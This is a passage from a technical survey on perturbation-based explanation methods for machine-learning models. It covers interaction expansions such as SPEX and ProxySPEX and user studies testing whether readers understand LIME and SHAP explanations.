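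Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the scalarizers on a small summarisation model whose probabilities they could read. They removed the words each explanation ranked highest and measured the change with three scores. Explanations based on log-probability did well on all three, so they recommend using log-probability whenever it is available. Among the text-only scores, BERTScore came closest to log-probability. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people thought the BERTScore explanations were faithful than the log-probability ones, though the survey measured only their impressions.

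MExGen also limits the computation needed for long prompts by first scoring whole sentences and then splitting only the top-ranked ones into phrases or words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this procedure, with the probability score, on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Unlike ContextCite, MExGen's version of LIME switches off only a few parts at a time, so its coefficients describe the model's behavior on prompts close to the original. It used about ten runs per part.

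*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses both kinds of score. It measures the drop in the original response's log-probability, then has the model write a new response without the top-ranked passages and compares the two responses by BERTScore. A large drop with a high BERTScore would mean that the passages affected the wording more than the content.

### Writing out the interactions

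All of the surrogates above give each part one number and add the numbers up. One can drop this assumption by adding terms for combinations of parts. Any function of $d$ on/off variables can be written exactly as

$$f(z) = \sum_{T} I(T) \prod_{i \in T} z_i ,$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of parts, including the empty set. The product is 1 when every part in $T$ is on and 0 otherwise, so $I(T)$ is what the combination adds beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. There are $2^d$ sets and $2^d$ presence vectors, which is why the expansion is always exact.

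For "not bad film" (0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with "not", 0.1 with "bad" and 0.8 with both), every term that contains "film" is zero, and

$$f(z) = 0.5 - 0.1\,z_{\text{not}} - 0.4\,z_{\text{bad}} + 0.8\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{bad}} .$$

If the two words acted separately, "not" would lower the output by 0.1 and "bad" by 0.4, leaving 0 for the whole phrase. The actual output is 0.8, and the last term, the interaction, accounts for the difference of 0.8. It has the largest coefficient in the expansion, but a linear surrogate has no interaction term. Converting the outputs to logits first, as ContextCite does, doesn't help in this case, because the interaction is then about 4.0, still larger than the effect of either word alone.

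Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use a related expansion, the Fourier transform for on/off variables:

$$f(z) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{\text{number of parts of } T \text{ that are on}} .$$

Here each term depends on whether an even or odd number of its parts are on. For "not bad film", $F$ is 0.45 for the empty set, −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair. The variance of the model's outputs over all presence vectors is the sum of the squares of these values without the empty set, $0.0225 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.0625$. The pair accounts for 64% of this variance, the same share that the linear fit left unexplained. Kang and colleagues prefer this form because small errors in the model's outputs stay small in $F$, whereas converting to $I$ can amplify them. For a pair that belongs to no larger interaction, $I = 4F$, which is again 0.8 here.

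### Why a few terms can be enough

With 1,000 sentences there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, too many to estimate every term. But most terms are close to zero. If an answer depends on only five sentences, every term that contains any other sentence is zero, and at most $2^5 = 32$ terms remain. This is consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that few sentences matter to a given statement.

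*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares language models' outputs on all $2^n$ masked versions of an input with a sum of only the largest interactions. The top 3% to 5% of the terms reproduced the outputs with little error. Checking every masked version is possible only for short inputs. For long inputs, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that about 200 terms predicted as well as the full set on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

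### Finding the terms with few runs

SPEX chooses its presence vectors according to a design instead of drawing them independently. It first runs the model on a structured set of 256 vectors. The Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and each term of the expansion contributes to one of them. If only a few terms are large, many sums contain just one large term. SPEX can then read off the size of that term, but not yet which parts it involves.

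To identify the parts in a term, SPEX repeats the runs with a chosen group of parts flipped (on becomes off and off becomes on) in every vector. A term changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its parts. For example, flipping only "not" changes the sign of the term for "not" and "bad", while flipping only "film" leaves it unchanged. Flipping each part separately would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 parts. SPEX needs only about 50 because it picks the groups from an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over noisy lines. Once it has identified a term, it subtracts that term from the other sums, which may isolate further terms, and repeats the process. For 100 parts, the whole design takes roughly 20,000 runs.

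That is a lot for a large language model, and ProxySPEX cuts it by a factor of about ten. Butler and colleagues observed that large interactions usually come with large smaller ones. To measure this, they removed one part at a time from each of the largest terms and computed the share of the resulting sets that were also among the largest. In "not bad film", the three largest terms belong to the empty set, "not", and the pair "not" and "bad". The pair scores one half because "not" is among the largest terms and "bad" is not. The other two score 1, so the average is 0.83. On the two tasks they examined, the average was always above 0.8.

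Decision trees find such patterns easily because a later split can depend on an earlier one. ProxySPEX therefore draws random presence vectors, runs the language model on them, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small trees added together, each correcting the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier terms of the trees exactly, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes this step as keeping the smallest set of terms that covers 95% of the total squared size.

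The trees may never find a pair of parts that matter only in combination, because if neither part has any effect on average, no first split improves the fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method does worse on interactions without this hierarchy. SPEX doesn't depend on a hierarchy, but it fails if there are too many large terms.

### How much accuracy the interactions add

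Both papers measure accuracy as the share of variance explained, $R^2$, on new random presence vectors. On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% more accurate than explanations with one number per part. ProxySPEX beat the Lasso by about 15% to 25% on average across four datasets, including long film reviews and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. As the number of runs grew, the Lasso's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising, as one would expect if the Lasso lacked the terms it needed.

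They found that SHAP often had a negative $R^2$, meaning that it predicted worse than always guessing the average. This happens even for "not bad film", where the Shapley surrogate's mean squared error is 0.08 and the variance is 0.0625, giving an $R^2$ of −0.28. Shapley values are designed to divide up the output on the full input, so a poor fit on inputs with parts removed does not make them wrong for that purpose.

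The gain from extra terms depends on the text and the number of runs. The two sentences in the Antarctica example acted almost independently, so extra terms would have added little, but Butler and colleagues' datasets include questions that require facts from several documents. ContextCite can work with 32 runs, while ProxySPEX used between about 1,300 and 5,300 for an input of 100 parts.

### Reading the terms

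Some of the interactions SPEX finds are easy to read and informative. For the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX found the interaction between them. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these human annotations were an unstructured set, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right text, but not that the model combined it in the way the interaction describes.

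Kang and colleagues also tested a puzzle where a runaway trolley heads *away* from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction alone doesn't prove this, but reworded puzzles could test it.

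Two hundred such terms are another matter. To predict what happens when one sentence goes, a reader has to find every term that contains it and add them up with the right signs. The numbers also depend on how one writes the expansion:

| Term | Adding words to the empty text | Removing words from the full review | Fourier form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| "not" | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.15 |
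| "bad" | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

All three columns reproduce the model exactly. "Bad" has a value of −0.4 in the first two, but in one column this means that adding the word to an empty text lowers the output, and in the other it means that removing the word from the review lowers the output. Someone who saw only the number could easily confuse the two meanings.

The form also affects the number of terms. If an answer needs at least one of ten copies of a fact, the expansion into products has 1,023 nonzero terms, while the conversion to "or" terms given by Butler and colleagues would need only one. Choosing the form that suits each input and translating the result into words is still largely manual. Both papers list the difficulty of reading interactions as a limitation and call for better ways to display them.

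Condensing interactions into one number per part can lose the information they were meant to add. Butler and colleagues list formulas for this, including the Shapley value, which uses only terms with an odd number of parts. In "not bad film", this drops the pair term that was supposed to explain the 0 for "bad", and the result is again 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

A better use of an accurate surrogate may be to search it. ProxySPEX, for example, finds the $r$ parts whose joint removal would change the surrogate's prediction most, then removes them from the real input to check the effect. Removing these parts changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those picked by the Lasso. The reader gets a short list of parts and their measured effect instead of the 200 terms.

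Checking whether a given prompt needs interaction terms takes little compute. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few of the random presence vectors and testing how well the linear surrogate predicts the model's outputs on them. If it predicts them well, one number per sentence is enough for versions of the prompt with about half of the sentences missing. If not, estimating the interactions is worth the extra runs.

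## Studies with people: do readers understand the parts as intended?

Testing a surrogate on held-out presence vectors shows whether it predicts the model. Finding out whether a person can predict the model from the surrogate's coefficients requires experiments with people. The obvious way to test whether the parts are meaningful is to show readers an explanation and ask them questions with known answers.

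*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. A person can run the model and translate its output into ordinary words, or translate the input into ordinary words and work out the answer in their head. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes always give the same answer. On this definition, interpretability depends on the reader and comes in degrees, since the routes may agree on only some inputs. Experimenters can't test every input, because 100 on/off pixels already allow about $10^{30}$, so they have to pick a few dozen and ask about those.

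### The wolf and the husky

The best-known study of how people read LIME explanations is in the 2016 paper that introduced the method. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

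"Why Should I Trust You?" reports a study of 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow labelled "husky" and a husky in snow labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

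| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly all of these readers understood a highlighted patch of snow and drew the right conclusion from it. Some of the change may not be due to LIME, though, because the study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Students could have worked out the rule from the photographs alone, since "wolf if there is snow" fits all ten predictions and "wolf if it is a wolf" fits only eight. Twelve students had already suggested snow unaided, and a second look would probably have added a few more.

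The counts say little about the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that it relied on snow because they had built it that way, and the students had no means of checking the highlighted regions against the model. If LIME had wrongly highlighted the snow behind a sound classifier's wolves, the students might have distrusted that classifier too. (Sokol and Flach's later doubt about mean-colour patches on snow concerns what LIME finds, so it doesn't affect these counts.)

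Two other experiments in the same paper tested crowd workers' judgments against the accuracy of real classifiers. Both classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the raw posts, including headers and author names, and scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new collection of religious and atheist websites. The other was trained on cleaned posts and scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers saw explanations of up to six posts, with six words each, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have given the wrong answer. With 100 workers per setting, the workers were good at picking the right classifier, and did best with LIME explanations of posts selected to cover many different words.

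In the other experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without them. After three rounds and about 11 minutes of work, the classifier did much better on the websites, which no worker had seen. Explanations that were merely persuasive could not have produced that gain. But the experiment had no comparison group of workers who saw a plain list of the classifier's vocabulary. Most people can tell that a poster's name has nothing to do with atheism, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from LIME's weights.

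### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs. In a forward test, participants predict the output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they see an input and its output, then predict the output after an edit to the input. Some earlier experiments had shown participants the explanation for the input whose output they had to predict, which reveals the answer because LIME displays a predicted probability.

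Hase and Bansal first had participants predict a model's outputs without explanations, as a baseline. Participants then saw explanations and predicted the same items again. The model was wrong on half of the items, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

Thirty-two undergraduates gave 2,166 answers about two neural networks. One judged the sentiment of film reviews, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000. Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor gives if-then rules, Prototype points to a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that flips the prediction. Composite combines LIME with these three. Without explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on the reviews and 70.7% on the census records. The next table gives the change with explanations in percentage points, with the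 95% margin, and the average rating from 1 to 7 for how well an explanation showed the reasons for a prediction.

| Method | Text: change | Text: rating | Table: change | Table: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.78 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.86 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.85 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.61 |
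| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.47 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on the tabular data is clearly above zero. It is the best evidence from this experiment that on/off explanations inform anyone, but it is fairly thin, since it rests on 179 answers from a handful of students. Hase and Bansal also compared the methods by type of test, which makes 20 comparisons in all. Two passed the usual 5% threshold, and about one would pass by luck even if no method worked. Composite included the LIME explanation and gained almost nothing on the same data, so either the extra material made the LIME explanation less useful or part of LIME's gain was luck. Practice is a less likely cause, because participants who saw the other methods also went through the items twice and some of them barely improved.

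The difference between text and table may come from what "off" means in each. A text coefficient estimates what happens when a word is deleted, but the counterfactual test replaced words with other words. In one item, a review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model rated it positive. The edited version replaced three words with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the model rated it negative. LIME's surrogate had an intercept of 0.91 and weights smaller than 0.04 for five words, so it predicted a positive review with or without them. That may well have been right for deletion, but the explanation had no information about the effect of adding "devoid". After participants saw explanations, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

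Readers did better on an item where "sucks" became "bothers", since anyone who knows English would expect the two words to have similar effects. Changing a value in a table often moves it into another range, which is close to what an off part means in tabular LIME. The same columns also appear in every row, so readers can apply what they learn from one explanation to the next. Hase and Bansal didn't test this account.

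Participants rated LIME's text explanations highest of the five methods, although these explanations improved their accuracy by only about one percentage point. Across all methods, the ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On text, the estimated effect of rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Asking people whether an explanation is good is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

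Later studies have mostly changed the kind of explanation or the kind of reader. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) used images, with explanations called structured attention graphs that show several combinations of visible patches and the network's confidence in each. Its 100 participants scored close to random before they saw any explanation. Afterwards, only people who had the graphs or simplified versions of them scored 8 or above. They also tended to take longer to answer. Like LIMEtree's pilot study, this suggests that readers can use information about combinations of parts, but that doing so takes more effort.

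Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran a much larger experiment with 340 people and 27,600 trials. Their explanations described the whole model rather than one prediction, either as a list of weights or as a decision tree, so the results are only indirect evidence about on/off coefficients. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with telling edible from poisonous mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. Participants did worse on counterfactual tasks than on forward ones. They also report that earlier comparisons of weights and rules conflict, and the wine and mushroom results suggest this is because the better format depends on the data.

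Other recent studies replace some or all of the readers with computer programs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained machine-learning agents on Hase and Bansal's task and found that accuracy across the conditions followed the same order as it had with people. After 16 training examples, the agents' accuracy was 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchor and 82.3% without explanations. But each agent received the explanation of the row it had to predict, a shortcut that Hase and Bansal had removed.

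*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) studies the explanations that language models write about their own answers. Language models make most of the predictions, and a smaller group of people provides a check on whether those predictions resemble human ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same kind of test and, like Hase and Bansal, compares accuracy with and without the explanation.

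The subtitle of *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) calls explanations written by language models "trust heuristics" rather than decision aids. In the paper's test, a language model plays a novice who sees the SHAP values for a prediction and a proposed change to some features, then predicts whether the output will rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or stay about the same. A novice who predicts wrongly may still have understood the values because, as the one-feature example showed, SHAP values don't determine which way the output moves when a feature changes slightly.

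### What practitioners misread

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that participants often read feature rankings and effects correctly, but four of them also mistook the sign and size of a feature's current contribution for a guide to which way they should change it. Four participants made the reverse mistake and inferred a feature's contribution from a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would alter a prediction. One reasoned that if a feature has to increase, it must have contributed negatively before. The paper calls such explanations "leaky" because readers fill in what the explanation leaves out with their own assumptions.

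Training in machine learning doesn't prevent misreadings. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), studied data scientists who used SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and needs no surrogate. The researchers left out LIME because it explains only single predictions.

Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with census data that contained planted errors. For example, they had overwritten the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Four of the 11 noticed. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, didn't know the reason, and decided that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it.

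A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience followed. When they described what the score axis on a chart of a single prediction meant, 5.6% were accurate and 16.4% partly accurate. Another 23.4% just repeated the axis title, and 54.6% misunderstood the chart, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, and describing an axis in words is harder than using a chart. But SHAP users did worse than GAM users on multiple-choice questions about the charts and reported a higher mental load.

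Kaur and colleagues gave about half of the respondents charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features seemed to matter most. These respondents trusted the underlying model less, but they found the explanations as reasonable as the others did and were as willing to deploy the model. Respondents with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

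### What readers take "absent" to mean

Neither Hase and Bansal nor Kaur and colleagues asked participants what they thought had happened to a part that was switched off. An absent feature in a surrogate explanation is one that the method has replaced with something else, whereas in ordinary speech it may be one that is false or that nobody recorded.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) offers some indirect evidence from work on machine-learning tools with social workers, doctors, satellite operators and other experts. The social workers screened reports of child abuse using a risk score from a linear model with over 400 features. They had trouble with features such as "role of child is sibling" with the value "FALSE", and preferred a plain negative statement such as "the child has no siblings". One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth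 lowered the risk score and couldn't imagine that this was "protective". The satellite operators' charts mixed real measurements with filled-in ones, which confused the operators until they could tell which were which. SHAP's usual back-map for tables also fills gaps with values that nobody measured for the person, and a bar chart of SHAP values doesn't show this.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants had to work out which features in pictures of simple animals mattered to a network. Thirty-eight participants expected the explanation to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One of them concluded that the animal's legs weren't relevant because the highlighted area always covered the whole animal. Superpixels often cut across objects or include some background, so readers with this expectation would often misjudge a LIME explanation too.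 Another 29 participants saw no change in the background of the generated example images and concluded that it was irrelevant.

A direct test would be easy to run. Participants would see a photograph, a coefficient for one patch, and three altered versions of the photograph in which the patch is grey, filled with its mean colour, or replaced by plausible scenery. They would say which version the coefficient refers to.

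### Features designed for the reader

From these projects and a review of 106 papers, Zytek and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of what can make a feature usable. Of the 106 papers, 47 mentioned interpretable features without elaboration, 30 offered some definition, and one measured interpretability with a user study. Besides properties that matter to developers, such as being predictive, the taxonomy lists these:

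| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes that the reader knows | "Age", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | Phrased as the reader would put it | "gender: male", not "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that the reader can reason about | Humidity, not its logarithm |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think that it relates to the outcome | Horsepower for a car's top speed, not colour |
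| Abstract concept | Combines raw features into an idea that experts use | "Participation", from hours of video and homework attempts |
| Trackable | Leads back to the raw data | An average heart rate shown with the original signal |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it | "Total miles per year", not "yearly miles" |

("Meaningful" is narrower in this list than in the earlier definition.)

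The taxonomy records what confused particular experts, and Zytek and colleagues do not claim it is complete. It is still useful for on/off parts because a part can fail at any row of the table. A tabular LIME bin such as "between 2525 m and 3192 m" is readable, but an ecologist thinks in foothills and alpine zones. Zytek and colleagues recommend cutting columns at the boundaries of categories like these. Social workers, for instance, relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager.

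Bins chosen this way can group rows that the model treats differently, which is the opposite weakness to bins cut by a decision tree. If the model's predictions change at age 15, for example, the coefficient for teenagers averages over rows on both sides of that change.

Merging features has a similar drawback. To give social workers less to read, Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into a single count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physical abuse referrals have a Shapley value of +0.30 and emotional abuse referrals −0.20. The merged "referrals" feature gets +0.10, and the values still sum to the right prediction. But a social worker could conclude that every kind of referral raised the score, when emotional abuse referrals lowered it.

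### Parts that readers draw

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets users define the parts of an image. They outline an object or upload a mask, such as one marking the lesions on a scan. The program then divides the areas inside and outside the outline into superpixels, and users can set how many each area gets. The rest follows LIME. No superpixel crosses the outline, so an object never shares a part with its surroundings.

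Twenty people, 40% of whom did not know LIME, used LIME and LIMEcraft on five photographs and filled in a questionnaire. They rated LIMEcraft higher on every question and particularly liked choosing their own superpixels. They disagreed about whether its image-editing tools helped them find a model's weaknesses, and whether they would use the program again. Hryniewska and colleagues didn't ask them to predict anything, so the study shows that people prefer parts that follow objects, but not that they understood the network better.

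A reader's choice of parts can also favour what the reader already believes. For the detector that needs three patches, a user who suspects the shape and outlines it as one part gets a coefficient of 1 for it instead of 0.25 for each patch. Anything the user ignores stays in fragments with smaller coefficients. Both explanations are correct for their own parts, but the one with the outlined shape makes the user's suspicion look much better supported.

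Hryniewska and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't notice a lesion won't outline it, so it may end up in a superpixel with healthy skin. People also don't necessarily pick the most informative regions. Zytek and colleagues describe two experiments in which one group chose the superpixels they considered most important for recognising an object, and participants then classified pictures from only a few superpixels. The superpixels people had chosen were not necessarily more helpful than those selected by applying SHAP to a model.

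Sokol and Flach's proposals include marking objects by hand, but they left user studies of these proposals to future work. A study of hand-marked objects would need to compare outlines drawn by readers with automatic ones on the same prediction questions.

The editing tools in LIMEcraft avoid some of these problems because they show how the model responds to a specific change. Changing the colour of a mole in one picture moved the classifier from 55% for the correct diagnosis to 99.8% for a different one. This result describes the classifier's behaviour regardless of how the user divided the image, but it takes a dermatologist to say whether the answer should have changed.

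### Persuaded or informed?

Unlike ratings and questions about trust, asking readers to predict the model's output can show whether they have learned something from an explanation or merely like it, if the experiment includes a baseline without explanations and items on which the model is wrong.

Kaur and colleagues' rearranged charts suggest a further control for prediction tests. Some participants would receive the real coefficients, and others would receive the same coefficients shuffled among the parts. If both groups improve equally, the improvement came from practice or closer attention rather than from the real coefficients.

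The wolf study could use the same idea with four groups of students. Two groups would judge the snow classifier and two a sound one. In each pair, one group would see explanations that highlight the snow and the other would see explanations that highlight the animal. If highlighted snow lowered students' trust whichever classifier they judged, they would be believing the explanation without any way to tell whether it was true. They could do better only if they were allowed to test the classifier on photographs they chose.

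The questions should also match what the method measures. To test a text coefficient fairly, a study should ask readers how the model's output changes when the word is removed. Separate questions can show whether readers wrongly extend the answer to new words or other reviews.

Such experiments need many more answers than most studies have collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, a study would need about 1,250 independent answers from each of two separate groups. Hase and Bansal collected between 179 and 320 answers for each combination of method and data type.
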